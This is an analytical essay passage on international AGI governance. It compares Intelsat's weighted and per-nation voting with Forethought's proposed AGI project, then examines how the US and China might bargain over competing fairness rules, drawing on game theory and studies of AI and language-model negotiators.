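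Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose its negotiating partners. Within a month of the law's passage, it decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, and it expected developing countries to favour one nation, one vote. American officials thus seem to have thought the per-nation rule would be hard to resist in a forum of states. The European countries negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The final conference lasted four days in July 1964, and *International Satellite Communications and the Law* lists 17 countries as participants.

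Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the resulting terms. Each member had a quota that fixed both its percentage of the costs and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. COMSAT, which represented the United States, had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. Of the estimated $200 million cost, COMSAT would pay $122 million and the Vatican $100,000. Dividing the votes equally among the 19 countries listed would have given each 5.3 per cent, and 15 of them had less than that under the quotas.

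COMSAT could pass ordinary decisions alone. On 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and charges, it needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at the start COMSAT also needed at least one European member. For four of the 14, the requirement could fall to 8.5 after sixty days without a decision, so the Europeans could delay a satellite launch or a contract but not block it permanently. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent together, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion as they joined. The American share could not fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent, however many countries joined.

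The other members had good reasons to object. The traffic estimates included domestic calls of over 2,000 kilometres, so calls to places such as Hawaii raised the American figure. COMSAT also managed the system, drafting the budgets, recommending the type of satellite and choosing most contractors. It cast 61 per cent of the votes when the members reviewed this work. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They got a promise to renegotiate instead. The permanent arrangements were supposed to take effect by 1970 and to give every member some part in setting general policy.

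### The division of powers in 1971

The permanent terms, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), divided decisions among three bodies. Each government was a "party" to the treaty, and its "signatory" was either the government itself or a telecommunications body it had chosen, such as COMSAT.

| Body | Votes | Main decisions |
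|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One per state | Treaty amendments, advice on general policy, relations with other organisations, confirming the director general |
| Meeting of Signatories | One per signatory | General rules on charges and access, the ceiling on capital, the investment needed for a seat on the board |
| Board of Governors | Weighted by investment, which followed use | Building and running satellites, budgets, contracts, rates of charge, appointing the director general |

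The first two bodies needed a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. On the board, a signatory with 10 per cent of the system's use had to provide 10 per cent of the capital, and its governor generally had 10 per cent of the votes. Use for most purely domestic services raised a signatory's investment but earned it no votes. The board was meant to have about twenty governors for the larger investors, some of whom formed groups to qualify. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five small signatories, however little they had invested.

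Governors' votes were weighted by investment, but none could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and any excess was split equally among the others. Suppose the American governor was entitled to 50 per cent and there were 20 others. Each of the 20 would gain half a percentage point, which would raise a governor with 1 per cent to 1.5 and one with 10 per cent to 10.5.

The board could approve a matter of substance with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to help it block the second. Under the 1964 terms, it could have blocked any proposal alone.

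The United States held 61 per cent of the vote in 1964, and its share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. The new terms, which took effect in February 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent. COMSAT also had to give up managing the system after a six-year transition. According to COMSAT, 54 nations had approved the permanent terms by its tenth anniversary. In an assembly of 54 nations with one vote each, the United States would have had less than 2 per cent of the votes.

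### What it costs to use two units

Intelsat gave states and investors powers of unequal value. The states' Assembly normally met every two years, and on general policy it could only give its views and make recommendations. The investors' board controlled the money and the satellites. Voting by nation had the most force on treaty amendments, which are important but rare. If governments divided control of a superintelligence in the same way, small states would want to know whether its goals were set by the treaty or by the board.

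Unlike a single voting rule, this division requires someone to decide where each rule applies. The 1971 treaty forbade each body to interfere with the others' powers and set procedures for deciding which voting rule applied. If the Assembly disagreed about whether a question was substantive or procedural, a simple majority decided. On the board, the chairman decided unless two thirds of the governors present overruled him, and each governor had one vote for this purpose.

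Negotiating all this took far longer than the 1964 conference. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* contains separate American papers on the assembly, the board, the manager, finance and regional systems. At the conference that opened in February 1969, Committee I dealt with the main bodies, their functions and their voting (*Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Committee III considered how often to recalculate investment shares and whether some members should have fixed ones (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, after two more conferences and a year of drafting by a working group. To take effect, it needed approval from two thirds of the existing members, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas.

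The United States Congress, which is older than Intelsat, also combines two ways of distributing votes. Each state has two senators, while seats in the House of Representatives are allocated by population. Both chambers must pass the same bill, so there is less need than in Intelsat to decide which body handles which questions, but either chamber can block the other.

Congress combines two of the equal divisions that might apply to superintelligence, by state and by person. Intelsat combined an equal vote for each state with votes in proportion to use. For superintelligence, votes in proportion to use would be closer to counting computing power than to giving each developer one share. Weighting votes this way avoids the dispute over which developers to include, since a member that hardly used Intelsat's system had hardly any votes on the board, but it also favours whoever is already ahead.

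### Forethought's proposal for AGI

Forethought argues that Intelsat is a useful model for an international project to build AGI because it worked and was acceptable to the country in the lead. Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, less than a year after the interim agreements, and the system covered the globe by 1969. The United States could have built it alone but preferred a joint project, mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Its allies got the technology and some influence. The joint project also changed the design. AT&T, the American telephone company, had planned satellites in lower orbits that would mostly have served rich countries, but Intelsat chose high orbits, which suited poorer countries better because the ground stations were cheaper.

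Forethought's later research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is not a founder, which is meant to make China more willing to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, except with its permission, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

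The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, weighted by equity, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as the goals of the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

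The second condition limits American power because any four founders could block a major decision by refusing to support it, even though eight of the nine would hold an average of less than 2 per cent each. The two-thirds vote might limit it much less. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American part would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Countries outside the founding group would have little influence in any case, because the nine founders start with 67 per cent between them, just over two thirds.

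Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy more to get one. Individual people hold no share by right in this design. A larger population increases what a government receives, and a person with money can buy equity without a vote, much as Americans could buy shares in COMSAT.

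Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible one. Forethought is also unsure whether an international project is a good idea at all. It worries mainly that such a project would be unusual and bureaucratic, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### Where satellites are a poor guide

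Forethought considers four differences between satellites and AGI. The benefits of AGI could be far larger, which might make agreement easier because even a small share would be worth a lot. Its military uses matter more, so governments would be more reluctant to share it, and Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founders. Governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites, which could make a joint project harder to establish. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it relies on Taiwanese and Dutch firms for advanced chips. This gives allies more bargaining power, but it may also encourage them to hold out for longer.

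Rivals may be a greater difficulty than any of these. Intelsat could proceed without the Soviet Union, which was behind in communications satellites and made few international calls. The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and remained small. China has leading AI developers, so an agreement that gave it no founding vote would leave out one of the parties most able to race. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include China. It would invite China to buy in later and would bar countries that are not in good standing from trade in AI.

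### Could the parties get there without talking?

Parties might agree on a very simple compound, such as half by state and half by population, without talks, but Intelsat's rules contain too many separate choices for that. Suppose a compound has five settings, such as the size of the cap and the majority each body needs, and each party independently picks the most obvious value for each setting with probability 0.9. Two parties would both pick all five obvious values only about 35 per cent of the time, and six parties would all do so about 4 per cent of the time.

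Some of the numbers would also be impossible to guess. The 8.5 votes in the interim agreement make sense only to someone who has added up the quotas of Canada, Australia and Japan. The talks in 1970 advanced when Japan and Australia offered a compromise that a working group could turn into a draft. Both countries had been brought in as a counterweight to the Europeans, which may have made them acceptable go-betweens. Talking gave everybody a specific text to focus on. Parties would also need such a text for the contributors' vote that Arbital adds to CEV.

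Intelsat's founders saved time by starting with a single rule and promising to replace it. Forethought proposes similar interim terms, which would end five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964, all sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. A country that controlled the first AGI might instead be much further ahead by the time talks resumed, and would have little reason to accept a smaller vote. To guard against this, Forethought proposes placing half of the data centres outside the United States, giving every founder's leaders access to switches that can shut down all the data centres, and, if technically possible, dividing the encrypted model among the founders so that using it requires two thirds of them. The promise to renegotiate would then depend on whether those controls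 still worked against a government with AGI.

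## Bargaining between parties that hold different rules

A compound rule requires each side to give up part of what it wants. Suppose the United States and China both refuse to do so while dividing 100 units of whatever a superintelligence produces, and that six American projects and four Chinese ones count as able to build it. The per-person rule gives the United States about 20 units and China about 80, because China has about four times as many people. The per-nation rule gives each country 50. The per-developer rule gives the United States 60 and China 40.

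If each government insists on its first-choice rule, the United States claims 60 units and China 80, or 140 in total. The per-nation rule is an obvious compromise because both rank it second, but China might well refuse it because it would get 30 units fewer than under its first choice, while the United States would get only 10 fewer. The example assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last.

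### Fair to which players?

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) imagined companies or governments that train AI negotiators separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a norm. Two such negotiators could both try to cooperate and still fail because their owners had different ideas of a fair outcome. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

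Welfare functions are formulas that express ideas of fairness by combining the players' payoffs into a score for each outcome. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function counts only the smaller one, and the Nash function multiplies them. Most theorists agree that the best-scoring outcome should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They also agree that the function should be impartial, so that swapping the players' names does not change the score.

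In a symmetric game, these conditions are enough. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. The first values Bach at 3 and Stravinsky at 2, the second values Bach at 2 and Stravinsky at 3, and both value going separately at 0. If they toss a coin that both can see to choose the concert, each expects 2.5, and every impartial welfare function supports that solution.

Now suppose that Bach is worth 4 to one friend and 1 to the other, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. The utilitarian function picks Bach, because its total is 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian function picks Stravinsky, because the worse-off friend gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash function picks the coin toss, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. A reasonable person could defend any of the three. Impartiality still rules out some choices in asymmetric games.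 If one option were worth 15 and 10 to the friends, and the other 1 and 11, no impartial function would choose the second.

By this classification, the division between the United States and China is symmetric, since the governments could reverse any split. Impartiality between them points to 50–50, so there should be no normative disagreement. The governments disagree anyway because neither impartiality nor symmetry determines who the players are.

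The split that maximizes the Nash function depends on who the parties are. Suppose nobody gets anything without an agreement, so the function is the product of the parties' shares. Evening out two unequal shares always raises the product, as 50 × 50 is more than 60 × 40, so it is highest when every party has the same share. If the parties are the two governments, the split is 50–50. If they are the ten projects, each gets 10 units and the split between the countries is 60–40. If they are the 1.76 billion people of both countries, it is about 20–80.

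Unequal disagreement outcomes change the result, as they did for the merged pair in Harsanyi's paradox. If the United States would expect 35 units from a fight and China 15, they would split the other 50 equally and end up at 60–40. An American government with that advantage could argue for the per-developer result without mentioning developers.

### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested their argument with two kinds of learning algorithm. LOLA has no explicit welfare function and chooses its moves partly by predicting how the opponent will learn from them. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates by maximising a welfare function its designers choose, and punishes opponents who defect.

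The agents played four games. Two, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The third was the unequal concert game, played repeatedly. The fourth was a version of the coin game in which the players' total gain is highest when they always collect certain coins together, but one player benefits more. A welfare function that penalizes inequality lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a coin alone.

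Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the two games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, they did somewhat worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. A pair got full marks for any outcome that was best under at least one of the welfare functions in use, so the low scores came from outcomes that were not best under any of them.

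Disagreement could also arise without anyone choosing a principle. In the concert game, different pairs of LOLA agents learned to choose different concerts, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate. In the altered coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. An American negotiator trained on the per-developer rule might react the same way to a Chinese demand for 80 units.

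Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies as a remedy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, each agent has a list of welfare functions it accepts, rather than a single one. If the opponent seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own list. It punishes only real defection. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

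Suppose the United States would accept the per-developer or per-nation rule, and China the per-person or per-nation rule. If each picks from its list at random, they will both name the per-nation rule one time in four, so agreement will take four attempts on average. The agents in the experiment had many rounds to reach agreement, and governments could make several attempts during talks.

Flexibility also leaves a party open to exploitation. If the United States would accept any of the three rules and China only the per-person rule, the United States will end up with 20 units. It could avoid this by removing the per-person rule from its list, but then the lists would not overlap and the talks would fail. Stastny and colleagues found no way around this trade-off between avoiding failure and avoiding exploitation. They also assumed that both agents knew each other's payoffs, but governments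 have reasons to misstate theirs.

### Language models at the table

The agents of 2021 were small programs trained for one game and, unlike language models, could not discuss their differences. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models share a stock of resources that each needed for its own private projects. Each model could send up to five messages before the two placed separate orders. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded the stock, both got nothing, much as the two governments might if they claimed 140 units out of 100.

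The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. In the most competitive games, the models could jointly earn at most half the sum of what each could have earned with the whole stock to itself. When copies of the same model played these games, they ordered too much in 78 per cent of rounds without communication and in about 30 per cent with it. Communication prevented most failures, but many remained even though each model could find the best allocation when working alone with full information. Some pairs settled on an equal split when another allocation would have earned more in total.

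Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies. In the most competitive games, Claude and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 30.0 per cent for two copies of Claude and 22.7 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Copies are good at giving the same answer, but this helps little when each must leave something for the other. The experiment does not directly test normative disagreement, because the models had different projects rather than different principles of fairness.

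Models tend to make modest demands when they aren't told how much to ask for. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including one where each player names a share of a prize. When different models played each other, they mostly demanded between 32 and 51 per cent, so two demands would rarely add up to much more than the whole prize. A government that wanted 60 or 80 per cent would have to instruct its model to demand that much.

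Such instructions can make coordination harder. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models playing a repeated game like the one about concerts got better at choosing the same option, but did much worse when given selfish personalities. Changing the model might matter too. Affonso found that cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations of Google's Flash models. But these rates did not predict how much a model would demand in bargaining.

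It is less clear how easily an opponent could exploit a model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, whereas people made concessions out of fairness. But in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), models almost always rejected a 7:3 split and accepted 6:4 mainly when the proposer was respectful and explained the offer well. An American proposal of 60–40 might therefore succeed with a good explanation, while a Chinese proposal of 20–80 probably would not.

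Parties can also agree on a poor deal. In the simulated markets of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models agreed easily, but Claude reached an efficient agreement (one that wasted no potential gains) only 21.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 14.5 per cent. For each model, only about 8 per cent of results were both efficient and fair.

### Refusing some of the time

If flexible negotiators invite exploitation and stubborn ones fail to agree, a negotiator might try to be flexible without letting stubborn opponents profit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two players get 8 each without an agreement. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks you should get 11 and they should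 get 13. Under his proposal, you would refuse that split, since accepting it would reward people for adjusting their ideas of fairness in their own favour. You could accept 10 for yourself and 11 for them, because they would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

Each side would list progressively worse bargains, starting with the one it considers fair, and they would look for one that both could accept. No bargain on the American list gives China more than 40 units, and none on the Chinese list gives the United States more than 20. At best, they can approach 20 for the United States and 40 for China. They would waste about 40 units, because their claims of 60 and 80 together exceed the 100 available by that amount.

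A commenter proposed a rule that gives each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves. Another objected that a party's own idea of fairness would then have no effect on its own payoff, so a slightly spiteful party could demand more without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem if each further step away from fairness slightly reduces the demanding party's payoff.

A later version uses chance instead of deliberate waste. *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference entry, attributes it to an informal suggestion by Yudkowsky. A responder who considers $5 out of $10 fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a smaller offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. An offer of $4 has an 83 per cent chance of success, so the proposer expects about $4.99. The exponent of 1.01 keeps the expected gain from an unfair offer slightly below the $5 from a fair one.

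The table applies the formula to an American government that thinks a 60–40 split is fair and faces different Chinese demands. In this example, both sides get nothing after a refusal.

| Chinese proposal (US–China) | Chance that the US accepts | China expects | US expects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 100% | 40.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| 50–50 | 79.8% | 39.9 | 39.9 | 79.8 |
| 40–60 | 66.4% | 39.8 | 26.6 | 66.4 |
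| 20–80 | 49.7% | 39.7 | 9.9 | 49.7 |

China gains nothing by demanding more than 40 units, but if it demands 80 anyway, the policy leaves the United States with an expected 9.9 units, about half of what it would get by accepting. The two sides together lose half of the total on average. If the United States proposed 60–40 to a Chinese government that used the same method and believed in 20–80, China would accept about a third of the time. The expected shares would then be 19.8 units for the United States and 13.2 for China.

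The policy works well against a government that is exaggerating and knows how the other will respond, because that government can stop exaggerating. It works badly when the governments sincerely disagree, which is likely because people tend to believe in the rule that favours them.

A thin margin also makes the policy fragile. If China thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that the United States would always accept, demanding 80 would give China slightly more on average than accepting 40. If that chance were 10 per cent, a United States that did not always accept would have to accept less than about 44 per cent of the time to make demanding 80 the worse choice. *Ultimatum Game* offers a similar explanation for why people refuse low offers more often than the formula recommends. In one set of results it quotes, responders accepted $2 out of $10 only 27 per cent of the time, so a proposer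 who offered $2 could expect $2.16 on average.

According to the entry, nobody has formally derived the policy from a theory of rational choice. The entry also cites Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining method can always avoid waste while giving the parties no reason to lie about what they want. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post, develops the 2013 idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

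A refusal also has to be final. Once the United States had refused 20–80, both governments would gain by reopening the talks, and China would have less to fear from a refusal if it expected them to reopen.

### Bargaining over the rule itself

The parties could instead agree on a procedure for choosing between their rules. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed such a procedure for two parties. Each party names a rule and claims what that rule would give it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that would give a party more than it claimed, and both parties apply their rules again to the remaining outcomes.

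Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 units, China has no use for more than 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. China names the Nash solution, which gives each party 50. The United States names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got: 66.7 out of 100 for the United States and 33.3 out of 50 for China. The claims of 66.7 and 50 add up to more than 100, so the procedure removes outcomes that give either party more than it claimed. The most the United States can now get is 66.7, so its rule gives it only 57.1. In later rounds that falls to 53.3, then 51.6, and approaches 50, while the Nash solution stays at 50–50. The United States therefore gains nothing by naming its favourite rule, and China would have got only 33.3 by accepting it.

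Van Damme proved that among rules that treat the two parties symmetrically, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every such game. If one party names it, the other can never do better by naming a different rule. When all 100 units are useful to both governments, every symmetric rule gives 50–50 immediately. The procedure would get stuck if the United States named the per-developer rule, which gives 60–40, and China named the per-person rule, which gives 20–80. Removing outcomes above 60 for the United States and 80 for China leaves both of those divisions available, so the governments would repeat the same claims forever.

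Later work showed that the winning rule depends on the procedure. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) recounts how Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was optimal in this sense. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a further change that favours the egalitarian solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's original procedure could waste some of the gains and proposed a fix. Parties who understood these results would have a reason to argue about the procedure instead of the rule.

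*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) extended the approach to any number of parties and allowed them to name any bargaining solution. The result is still the Nash solution, which gives the bargaining parties equal shares if they have equal positions and value each unit equally. Because the shares go to the bargaining parties, they need a list of parties before they start.

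Other procedures build on what the parties agree about. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed one that improves the disagreement outcome in stages until nothing remains to divide. If each stage guarantees each side the smaller of the two amounts that the rival rules would give it, the United States is sure of at least 20 units and China of at least 40 after the first stage. Dividing the remaining 40 in the same way adds 8 and 16, and with further stages the totals approach 33.3 for the United States and 66.7 for China.

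This method favours whoever concedes less. If the United States had claimed all 100 units and offered China nothing, China's guaranteed amount would have been zero at every stage, and the United States would have ended up with everything. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on a short list of recognised rules and restrict themselves to it. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) proposes another method, based on concessions.

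Here is how several simple methods would settle the dispute between 60–40 and 20–80.

| Method | United States | China | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets what the other thinks it deserves | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Repeated minimum guarantees | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Midpoint between the two splits | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| In proportion to claims of 60 and 80 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Both sides' second choice, the per-nation rule | 50 | 50 | 0 |

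The midpoint counts the two governments equally, so it is less neutral than it seems. If the ten projects were weighted equally instead, and each supported its own country's rule, the average would be 44–56. Weighting people equally on the same assumption would make it about 28–72.

### When conceding beats fighting

How long a government holds out should depend partly on how much a fight would destroy. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes whatever is left. If the fight destroys 60 per cent of the value, 40 units remain and each side can expect 20, which is what the United States gets under the per-person rule. The United States would therefore do better to accept that rule if a fight would destroy more than 60 per cent, and to fight if it would destroy less. China gets 40 under its worst rule, so it should prefer conceding to fighting whenever the fight would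 destroy more than 20 per cent.

| Value destroyed | Each side expects from fighting | Rules that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | Per-nation |
| 50% | 25 | Per-nation and per-developer |
| 70% | 15 | All three |

A more destructive fight gives both sides more reason to agree, but it also increases the number of rules they both prefer to fighting, and they may disagree about which to adopt. If a fight would destroy 10 per cent, both sides do better than fighting only under the per-nation rule. If it would destroy 50 per cent, the United States can credibly refuse the per-person rule. If each side could only insist on its best rule or accept the other's, China would expect that refusal and accept 40.

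At 70 per cent, each side would rather give way than fight, but each would also like the other to give way first. Roth's model of two focal points has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. In it, China gives way one time in nine and the United States 38 per cent of the time, so both hold out and fight about 55 per cent of the time. The model did not fully explain Roth's own data, and it leaves out the per-nation rule, which both sides would prefer to fighting. Still, the parties may fight even when a settlement would be better for all of them.

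If refusal leads to a damaging fight, the required rate of random refusal also changes. If China could expect 15 units from fighting, the United States would have to refuse a demand for 80 more than 61 per cent of the time to make that demand less attractive to China than accepting 40. Someone who refuses $2 in a laboratory loses little, but few presidents would start a war because of a random number. The policy would not deter China if China doubted that the United States would follow it.

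These figures also depend on both sides knowing the odds and caring only about the average result. A fight that destroys half the value gives each side an even chance of 50 units or nothing, and a cautious government might prefer a certain 20. Overconfidence makes agreement harder. If each government thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 per cent of the value, each would expect 56 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units could give both that much. Secrecy about progress in AI makes this mistake more likely.
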